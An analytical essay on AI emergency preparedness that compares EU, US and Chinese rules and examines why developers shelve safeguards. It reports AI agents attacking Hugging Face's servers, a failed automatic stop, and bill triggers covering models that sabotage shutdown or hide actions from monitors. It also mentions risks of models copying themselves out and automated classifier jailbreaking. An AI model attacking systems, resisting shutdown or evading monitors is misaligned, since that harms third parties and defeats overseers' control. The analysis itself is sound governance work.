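The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €50 billion in turnover, 3 per cent is €1.5 billion, which would pay for a great deal of the work needed to keep safety measures ready.

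*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to limit a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for new safeguards if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company. This procedure suits cases where a company refuses to fix a model, but it is much too slow for a model that is attacking another company's servers. A recall also cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

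So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The safety requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. On 6 November, more than three months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still trying to establish basic facts. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved, and which incidents had happened in Europe.

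Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents. One likely difficulty is that many of the Act's duties concern models on the European market, while most of the July activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Under the Code, companies should manage risks throughout development, including before release, but the Code is a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend it. If the experts who favour a narrow reading are right, the EU's most detailed rules may not cover some of the models that developers find hardest to control.

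### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares several countries' rules. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it will add when a model crosses a threshold. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to report it.

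The duty to follow the framework matters more than the duty to publish it, because it can make a voluntary promise legally binding. But the company still chooses most of what it promises, and the law could encourage it to promise less. The lawyer Lily Li identified the same problem with public commitments in general.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same text as California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents and sets the maximum penalty for repeat violations at $3 million, compared with $1 million in California. Either penalty would add little incentive in the earlier example, where keeping one measure ready costs $10 million a month. A company is more likely to comply because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or stricter laws.

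OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company meets California's law and the EU Code. Six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests that its best monitors did not cover. The framework may well have satisfied the authorities, but a written procedure for responding to incidents could not make up for the missing monitoring.

Illinois is due to start requiring audits in 2028. These could bring companies' practice closer to their plans, since an auditor can compare a company's records with its promises. How much the audits help will depend on their scope. An auditor who checks that a shutdown procedure exists and that someone is responsible for it will learn less than one who times how long staff take to stop a test model.

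### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, would go furthest towards requiring a working safety measure. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argued that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

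The bill described in Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* would require large developers to maintain the ability to block accounts, stop a model from processing new requests, reduce its computing power, disable particular functions and shut it down completely. A developer might also have to move customers to a backup system or an earlier model. A company with a working fallback will find it much easier to switch a model off.

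The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use these controls after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. An AI system's unintended conduct would qualify if it caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. An incident would also qualify if the system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors, or pursued a goal the developer never intended. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might have the company restrict a model's access before demanding a full shutdown. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could check compliance with audits and on-site inspections.

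These triggers differ in how early they appear and how easy they are to establish. Investigators can count deaths and estimate damage, but only after the harm has happened. Evidence that a model disabled its monitor can appear earlier and is still fairly concrete. Deciding whether a model was pursuing an unintended goal could take months, and in one sense any model that misbehaves is pursuing one.

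Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports fines under the act of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, who thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law in time to stop a cyber intrusion. He expects misuse or unforeseen problems instead, and warns that companies might do only what the law requires instead of competing to be safer.

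Thierer is probably right about speed. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, while OpenAI's central system aims to halt a workload within 35 seconds of a decision. But the duty to maintain the switch would help even if the government never used it, because the company could act first. Regulators can't assume that a company will be able to shut a model down, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026.

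His concern about a low standard is harder to dismiss, since the bill's value would depend on how demanding the inspections were. A requirement to stop a realistic workload during an unannounced drill would be hard to meet with paperwork alone.

The bill also might not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack, because such a model earns nothing. As Anadolu describes it, the bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, are offered to outside users, and earn the company at least $500 million a year. It would probably cover a successful public model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. Removing the revenue test for models that can use tools would bring the bill closer to covering the danger that prompted it.

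The bill has not become law. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists it as under deliberation as of 23 July, the day it was introduced. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so unless this one passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The November 2026 election may have improved its chances. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, sees signs that large majorities in both parties could support kill switches and incident reporting. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. By Wiblin's count of the new Congress, Democrats would need about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House to join them.

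Two other bills would apply to models that companies use only internally. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The act would also give developers 72 hours to report critical incidents and require them to say whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that show, without prompting, that they can materially speed up AI research. These reporting duties would give the government earlier information, but they would not require a company to be able to stop the model.

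### China's four phases

China starts from a general system for disasters and has begun to fit AI into it. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, which Zhang and colleagues apply to AI:

1. Prevention and preparedness, when a developer might set capability thresholds and prepare safeguards for each one.
2. Monitoring and early warning, which could include regular tests for dangerous abilities and a watch for suspicious use.
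3. Response and rescue, when a company might suspend a model and report to the authorities.
4. Recovery and reconstruction, when investigators look for the causes and the company revises its procedures.

A company builds a standby measure in the first of the four phases, detects the trigger in the second, uses the measure in the third and repairs it in the fourth. The scheme's main advantage over the American state laws is that it covers recovery. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the recovery phase to hold regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses, which would also keep the measures in working order.

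The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" as an area for public monitoring and prevention, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. This brings AI into a system that already assigns responsibilities and moves resources quickly. The plan does not specify which model would count as an emergency or what a developer must have ready.

In September 2025, a national standards committee known as TC260 issued more detailed emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend real-time automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They also call on companies to invest before an emergency, respond quickly during one, and assess their performance afterwards. But they are guidance, and they do not focus mainly on the most serious dangers.

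Since August 2023, China has legally required companies to register AI services that could influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment before releasing them. The government therefore checks services before release, whereas the American state laws mostly rely on published frameworks. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. A model could pass every question about prohibited speech without anyone testing how well it can attack a power grid.

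Voluntary policies have not filled the gap. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, which closely match the two triggers discussed earlier. But according to a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Zhang and colleagues recommend making frontier safety frameworks compulsory and argue that thresholds and planned safeguards would fit naturally into the first two phases.

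In early 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent whose code anyone can use, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because they worried about data security. They could act fast because the state controlled the users. That control would be less useful against a model that was already running on private computers or had escaped from a developer's laboratory.

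### What governments hold themselves

Governments need some staff of their own who can inspect AI models, because a legal power to inspect is of little use without them. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They cited the UK's AISI as an example to follow. Although it has no regulation to enforce, AISI had hired leading technical staff by seeking them out, paying well above usual government salaries and recruiting quickly.

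The Commission's workload could also grow faster than its staff. The chairs wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. But the AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or sets priorities, its evaluators could spend much of their time on models that are no longer near the frontier.

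The chairs also complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of watching for new developments. The office has made some progress since then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research at a meeting in November 2026. Wiblin wants the US Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, through legislation that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

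Governments also need a way to hear from companies quickly. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting up dedicated channels between developers and the authorities before an emergency. If a government office had received alerts from victims and been able to ask every large developer to check its logs, it might have traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI sooner.

A government can also have a law ready before it is needed. New York's law takes effect about a year after the governor signed it, and California's took effect after about three months, not counting the time to write and pass them. OpenAI's models went from their first High rating in cybersecurity to a possible Critical rating in six months. If legislators start drafting only when a model is close to a threshold, the law will probably take effect after the model has crossed it.

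Wiblin therefore wants people to draft good legislation before the next shocking incident. He expects the will to act to be ten or even 100 times greater afterwards, but the discussion to get worse as angry voters and less informed legislators join it. Amodei's proposed waiting periods could be part of such a draft. A prepared law needs very little upkeep, but it goes out of date like any other standby measure. For example, a bill written around chatbots would have missed most of what went wrong in 2026.

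### Preparing to pace AI research

Fist, Khan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the automation of AI research. If a slowdown became necessary, they would want officials to set thresholds for severe risk and encourage any company that crossed one to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. They argue that this will be impossible without preparation, because officials would not know how far each company had automated its research and rival countries could not check each other's compliance.

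They also argue that preparation could win political support from people who oppose a slowdown, because it makes a badly designed one less likely. If AI causes serious disruption and the government has no targeted response ready, public anger may lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

To keep the preparations cheap, they propose five tests. A policy should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
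- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and speed it up if it can
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse

Their 23 recommendations cover seven areas, including greater transparency, government expertise, technology for verifying agreements, and society's ability to recover from disruption. Incident reporting and verification research do well on all five tests, and the research should probably start early because it has a long lead time. A ten-year halt in producing training chips would fail the third test badly if the risks turned out to be small.

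The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to judge. A working switch is useful after any serious malfunction, and its cost falls on a few large companies. But an official might misuse the power to shut down a company's main product, so how well the bill does on the fifth test depends on what limits a shutdown order.

The tests for whether a policy is low-regret are less neutral than they look, because the result can depend on a guess about how a rival will react. Fist and colleagues also recommend extending America's lead over China, partly to gain time and bargaining power. If China responded by speeding up its own programme, the policy could make a later agreement harder. That risk makes it a much less certain choice than hiring evaluators.

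### Limits on emergency powers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, asks instead what governments should be unable to do. Many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks. These laws often define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any man-made danger to life or property, and some let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Public fear of AI could tempt a governor to use such powers before there is a real emergency.

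Cato's evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Voters in Pennsylvania limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Other states passed limits of their own, but only after governors had used the powers and the argument had become partisan. Cato wants to settle the rules for AI in advance:

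- A governor would need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved.
- A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- Each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence, and the law would list which powers apply to AI.

These limits would still let a governor act in the first hours of a crisis. The requirement for objective findings is harder to meet, because several of the most important decisions in 2025 and 2026 were made under uncertainty. Cato would not let a laboratory's internal warning justify emergency powers without independent scrutiny. OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra would therefore not have been enough to justify them, even though the warning turned out to be correct.

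The activation rule could reconcile the two. With the earlier example's figures, a government should order a release delay costing $20 million a month once the probability reaches 2 per cent. If its only effective option were to take over data centres at $500 million a month, it should wait until the probability reached 50 per cent. A well-drafted law could let officials request a short delay or an inspection on weak evidence, and reserve Cato's stricter test for powers that do more damage when officials are wrong.

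Cato's proposal also depends on the government capacity that Fist and colleagues want to build. An independent body cannot confirm within hours that an AI system disrupted a power grid unless it already has experts, access to the company's records and some practice. If a state adopts the strict trigger but doesn't fund the body, its governor will either be unable to act in a real emergency or fall back on the older, broader powers.

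### The duties compared

| Rule | What it requires | Trigger | Deadline | Who checks that the measure works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A plan for the next tier, working safeguards for the current one, and incident records | A new tier, a trigger point or a serious incident | First incident report in 2 to 15 days | The company first; the AI Office can evaluate the model |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Compliance when the Commission asks for a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | Depends on the request | The Commission |
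| California SB 53 | A published framework that the company follows | The company's own thresholds; imminent danger to life | 24 hours for imminent danger | Mainly the company; the state can seek penalties |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A detailed framework that the company follows | The company's own thresholds; a safety incident | 72 hours for incidents | Mainly the company; the state can seek penalties |
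| Illinois, from 2028 | An audit | The audit schedule | Starts in 2028 | Auditors, within the scope the law gives them |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A working ability to restrict or shut down a model | Loss of control, ten deaths or $100 million in damage | As soon as practicable after an order | Federal auditors and inspectors |
| China's 2023 Interim Measures | A security assessment and registration | Release of a service that could influence the public | Before release | Regulators, mainly for harmful content and ordinary security |
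| China's 2025 emergency guidelines | Monitoring and response procedures, as guidance | Incidents at four levels of severity | Depends on the incident | Mainly the company |

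## Why are prepared measures shelved, and what prevents it?

Shelving means letting a prepared or promised measure lapse before anyone needs it. A company can withdraw a measure openly, or it can stop testing it, reassign the people who understand it, or rewrite the requirement behind it. Most of the laws now in force require developers to write plans and report incidents, so the developer usually decides whether a safeguard stays ready. Five pressures lead companies to shelve measures: upkeep with no visible benefit, false alarms, deadlines that are hard to meet, reorganised teams, and competitors that don't take the same measures. The AI cases support some of these explanations much better than others.

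### Upkeep without a visible return

The cost of keeping a measure ready appears in every budget, but the harm it would prevent isn't visible until the danger arrives. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent monthly chance of a crossing made readiness worth $5.5 million a month, so an existing measure with upkeep of $5 million a month was just worth keeping. The chance that five years pass without a crossing is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55 per cent. A manager who rightly kept the measure would therefore be more likely than not to spend $300 million over those five years without using it, and anyone looking for savings would see the expense but no benefit.

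AI companies publish too little about upkeep to show how often prepared measures are shelved. The nearest documented case is a delayed Anthropic project to simulate a research environment under extreme security, described in *Previous goals* (2026), the company's archive of finished or changed safety goals. A first inventory of parts and costs was due in May 2026. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to the end of September so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It did produce the inventory, but reported in October that it had concentrated on software prototypes and had not focused on matching physical security, "in favor of other work". Projects with long lead times are easy to postpone because other work is usually more urgent.

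### Warnings that come to nothing

False alarms can weaken belief in a threat, and a developer that activates safeguards at a 2 per cent chance of a threshold crossing, as in the earlier example, will raise many. Customers whose requests were blocked each time might start to doubt the company's tests.

So far, AI developers have kept their safeguards even without confirmation that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced a confirmed crossing for the first three models they safeguarded as a precaution, yet both kept the protections for later models. More capable models followed within months, which probably kept the threat credible. Safeguards would be harder to maintain if no dangerous model appeared for ten years.

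A check that never finds anything new may be more likely to be shelved than one that raises false alarms. In 2026, Anthropic set up a process to check samples of the data and rewards it uses late in training for conflicts with its constitution, the published statement of how Claude should behave. The process found nothing beyond what existing reviews were already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later run on another sample also found nothing.

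Stopping makes sense if the process only duplicates other reviews, but a few runs cannot establish that. After ten runs without a new finding, as many as 26 per cent of runs could still have something new to find, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If the process misses half of such problems, that limit rises to 52 per cent. Anthropic has not published the number of runs. It could learn more by planting known faults in the data and seeing which reviews catch them. If the new process caught faults that the others missed, it would be worth keeping even though it had not yet found a real one.

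### Requirements that shrink before they fall due

A company learns how hard a requirement is to meet as the deadline approaches, when it also has the most to gain from changing the requirement. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic because it keeps a detailed public record of its policy changes, and its competitors may be no more consistent.

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", which would have made it plan one level ahead. It dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in distinct levels, so defining tests for a whole level in advance would add needless complexity. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider all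 its thresholds whenever it adopted stronger safeguards.

Obsolete and Anthropic disagreed over whether the company had still defined ASL-4 in time. An Anthropic spokesperson also denied that the company could change its policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose a change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body Anthropic created to hold itself accountable. Obsolete had complained that the main version history did not mention the promise's removal, but later added that a marked-up copy linked from the same page did discuss it.

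Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy supports both sides. It describes an ability that would call for ASL-4, which is substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it gives almost no detail about the protections a model with that ability would need, beyond a plan to add more later. This gap matters more than the missing tests, because the protections would probably take longer to develop.

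Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. A footnote defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, the exclusion covers the employees best placed to steal a model.

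Anthropic justified the change using its threat models. The biological attacks it feared would require many people to have an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also thought few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. This argument is weakened by the fact that one employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded copy, though Anthropic's two-person approval rule and other controls make such a theft harder. Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" in its online version history. The change lowered what the company had to demonstrate before activation, but not necessarily the security it had.

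In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a more demanding requirement. Version 2.2 had required, at a minimum, security against theft by states once AI could fit about two years of progress into one. The 2026 rewrite moved security of that kind into its recommendations for the whole industry. Less than nine months later, The Times of Israel reported, Anthropic told regulators that it had met its threshold for AI research. If Anthropic had kept the old requirement, it would probably have applied around then, though perhaps not on the same day, because the two versions measure progress differently.

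GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, stresses that the rewrite did not lower any of the company's existing protections. The same may be true of the 2025 changes. Anthropic kept the safeguards it was running and dropped promises about those it had not yet built. An outsider who checks only the safeguards in force would miss this kind of shelving.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the company's 2024 policy, notes that the first version covered "containment", which included the risk of a model copying itself out of the company's systems, while the second covered only security. According to the critique, the original did little about this risk at ASL-3, so Anthropic may have lost less protection than the wording suggests, but it lost a reason to start working on the problem early.

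### Who is responsible for the whole measure?

A reorganisation can give every part of a safeguard an owner but leave nobody responsible for making the parts work together. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

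OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin points out that in both accounts, the work is now divided among separate subject owners. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team.

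The name matters less than whether someone still does the work that spans all the subjects, such as specifying the missing safeguards for Critical models. Jain could do this or give the job to someone else. OpenAI's early warning about Astra came about a week after the reported change, and the company tightened its controls quickly, so the reorganisation evidently did not stop it from responding. But an emergency attracts attention however a company arranges its teams. Any damage from the change would more likely be to measures that nobody expects to use soon, and outsiders might not notice it for years.

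### When rivals go without

A company that keeps an expensive safeguard while a competitor does without it may lose customers, and may conclude that the safeguard does little to reduce the total danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first has to confirm rigorously that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

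These conditions prevent OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards quietly, and the clause applies only after a rival has released a model. The condition on overall risk could be hard to meet. If a rival's unguarded model gave attackers a 1 per cent chance of success and OpenAI's would give them 3 per cent, removing OpenAI's safeguards could triple the harm. If the two models were equally useful to attackers and equally easy to obtain, removing the safeguards might add very little harm. The promise to stay more protective gives less assurance, because OpenAI would be compared with the least careful developer.

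Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote to Version 2.2. It could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. To use the clause before the other developer had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to rely on a forecast about that developer's model.

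Neither company appears to have announced using its clause, but competition is the best-supported of the five explanations because Anthropic gave it as the reason for dropping its general pause commitment. Competition also seems to affect work that companies have not formally dropped. Obsolete cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days. Faster tests could explain part of that cut, so it does not by itself show that the testing got worse.

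### How well companies kept earlier promises

These cases come from two companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 companies that signed the same eight commitments, 15 in 2023 and one in 2024. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gives a company a point for each one where its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

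The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. One of the three questions on this subject was whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats, the same kind of protection that Anthropic narrowed in 2025.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. The company might have kept good security private, which is a legitimate choice, and some of those that scored zero hardly develop models. The scores also don't show whether a company dropped a measure or never started it, or whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The study is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of how much companies have shelved. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,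 Clare and colleagues, 2025) also describes companies as inconsistent in keeping voluntary commitments, but it relies on a single study with the same main result on weight security.

### Telling revision from abandonment

Developers should drop some measures. A classifier may block useful work without stopping attackers, or better evidence may show that a threat was less serious than expected. Restrictions on an old model also lose value once anyone can download an equally capable one. Bengio and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so restrictions could lose value quickly.

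The most useful test is whether the company would have made the change even if the requirement had been easy to meet. Reasons about the threat or how well the safeguard works would still apply in that case, but reasons about cost or deadlines would not. It also matters whether anything else now does the same job.

In 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that frequent deadlines had made its staff rush and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. A slower, better test can be the safer choice if models are not improving too fast, even though extending a missed deadline looks suspicious. The table applies the same reasoning to the other cases.

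| Change | In favour of justified revision | In favour of shelving |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to define ASL-4 in advance (March 2025) | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels; the company now reviews all thresholds at each upgrade | ASL-3 was weeks away, and the protections for ASL-4 were still largely undefined |
| Insiders with access to weights left out of ASL-3 security (May 2025) | The main biological threat came from jailbreaks; controls on insiders remained | Eight days before activation, with no replacement requirement |
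| Security against states moved to industry recommendations (February 2026) | Existing protections stayed in place | The reason was competition, and the company reported meeting a similar threshold that November |
| Routine check of training data stopped (2026) | It found nothing that other reviews had missed | No published test of whether it would catch a serious fault |
| OpenAI's Preparedness work divided by subject (July 2026) | Named leaders remain and report to the head of safety | No public account of who maintains the whole system |

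Anthropic's move away from security against states is the clearest case of shelving. The company still considers such security desirable, so it was not responding to evidence that the threat had gone away. The ASL-4 promise and the insider rule are less clear cases, though the timing weakens Anthropic's explanation of both. OpenAI's reorganisation is in the table only because of what it might lead to.

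### Two public-health cases

Governments have kept medical equipment and factories in reserve for much longer than AI developers have kept standby safeguards. In 2006, fear of bird flu led California to build a reserve that included three 200-bed mobile hospitals, 2,400 portable ventilators and 50 million protective masks. A March 2020 investigation by the Los Angeles Times and the newsroom Reveal put the cost at more than $200 million. In 2011, facing a budget deficit of about $26 billion, the state stopped paying to store and maintain the reserve. This saved at most $5.8 million a year, according to state budget records cited in the investigation.

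Maintaining California's ventilator reserve for 34 years would have cost less than buying it did. If a severe pandemic had a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, the upkeep was worth paying for as long as the reserve would prevent at least $290 million of harm when one came. California gave the ventilators to local hospitals and health agencies without money to maintain them, and it no longer had a central reserve when COVID-19 arrived. This is a clear example of the pressure of invisible benefits, because the state gave up the reserve after it had already paid most of the cost.

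The second case shows that continued funding is not enough. In 2012, the US health department partnered with three centres, in Maryland, North Carolina and Texas, to supply vaccines in an emergency. Two years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged it too soon to assess the partnerships' effect. In 2020, the government called on one partner, Emergent BioSolutions, to make COVID-19 vaccines at its Baltimore plant, although inspectors and a federal adviser warned that year about the plant's quality controls and staff training. In early 2021, the plant contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from another vaccine, spoiling up to 15 million doses. Regulators halted production for months, and the government later ended its agreement with the company.

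California cut the budget for its reserve and gave it up. The Baltimore plant still existed and had a government contract, but it could not reliably do the job at the scale the emergency required. In the terms used for AI safeguards, officials had treated the plant as ready when parts of it existed only on paper.

### Where the comparison fails

An AI safeguard can lose value even if nothing in it breaks, because models change and attackers learn. A ventilator from 2006, by contrast, would still have helped a patient in 2020 if maintained. Anthropic's public jailbreak contests covered three generations of its biology classifiers between April and September 2026. Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence that bypassing safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to developing and maintaining them.

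A company can shelve a classifier by failing to maintain it. Suppose an unmaintained classifier loses half of its effectiveness every six months. After 18 months, it would prevent only an eighth of the $1 billion of monthly harm in the earlier activation example. The developer would then need a 16 per cent chance of the threshold being crossed to justify switching it on, up from 2 per cent. The upkeep budget for an AI safeguard therefore has to cover redevelopment as well as storage.

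AI developers also have advantages that health officials lack. They can test their own safeguards by attacking them every day, while vaccine makers cannot practise on a virus that does not exist yet. Developers also control whether they train a new model and when they release it. Unlike California, which could not postpone the pandemic until it had replaced its ventilators, a developer that discovers it has neglected a safeguard can hold back the model that needs it.

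### Budgets, drills and everyday use

A protected budget addresses the problem that ended California's reserve. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to need 5 to 10 per cent of employees, a figure outsiders could check. Version 3.4 makes an officer responsible for "sufficient resources" and gives no figure. A fixed share of staff is a crude standard because a fast-growing company could meet it by hiring people to do something less useful, but it is harder to cut unnoticed than an unspecified amount. Another option is to fund safety measures from the budget of the work that creates the risk. If each training run's budget has to cover its own monitor, spending on monitoring rises with the number of runs, and nobody has to defend it separately each year. There is no direct evidence yet that either approach prevents shelving in an AI company.

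The evidence for drills is better, though most of it is failures that a drill might have revealed, such as the automatic stop that did not work at OpenAI in September 2026. In Version 2.2 of its main policy, Anthropic promised to run exercises for pausing training, a security incident involving model weights, and severe jailbreaks. The governance commitments in Version 3.4 do not include that promise, though the company may still hold exercises.

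Automation could make drills much faster. Anthropic built a system that searches for ways past its biology classifiers and compared it with the best human entries in its contests. Anthropic reports that, across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the contests. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and tested only one kind of safeguard. If the result holds up, a developer could test a stored classifier every time it trains a new model, which would directly address the ageing problem.

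Everyday use is the best protection for measures that do not disrupt other work. Anthropic is developing a way to verify that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, in case a sophisticated attacker secretly alters a model. As part of the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the text its models produce internally, which has caught one rare and harmless fault. The system now has a practical use, and the people who run it will notice if it stops working. OpenAI gained a similar benefit when it ran early biology safeguards on models it considered below the threshold. The vaccine centre in North Carolina also makes seasonal flu vaccine, so its staff produce a licensed product every year. COVID-19 did not test whether this would have protected the centre from the problems Baltimore had.

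A company can't use a full shutdown every day, and restricting users has its own drawbacks. The company therefore has to rely mostly on drills to keep those measures ready.

### Review dates, notice and outside audit

A review date exposes neglect by forcing someone to decide whether to continue a measure. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. Under Version 3.4, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must describe the safeguards in force and any notable changes. The reports are more frequent and more public than the old reviews, but they are a less direct check because nobody has to reapprove each safeguard.

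One review date led Anthropic to make and explain a decision on time, though it could not make the company commit to more. Anthropic had promised to study how its data retention rules affect its ability to detect misuse, and to announce within six weeks whether it would set a new goal. It finished the study on 29 March 2026 and announced on 5 May that it would not set one. It was starting a major project on the subject but thought a public deadline would not help.

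Public notice gives critics a chance to object before a measure is dropped. Anthropic used to promise to publish policy changes before they took effect, but it now promises to publish them "prior to or on" the effective date, which allows it to give no advance notice. Even under the older rule, the company announced the insider change just over a week before it activated ASL-3.

There is some evidence that readers would use a longer notice period well. After the February 2026 rewrite, readers pointed out two unclear passages, including one about the company's freedom to pause, and Anthropic clarified both within six weeks. Thirty days' notice would have allowed that discussion to happen before the rewrite took effect. A company would need an exception to the notice period for urgent security improvements, but not for changes that reduce protection.

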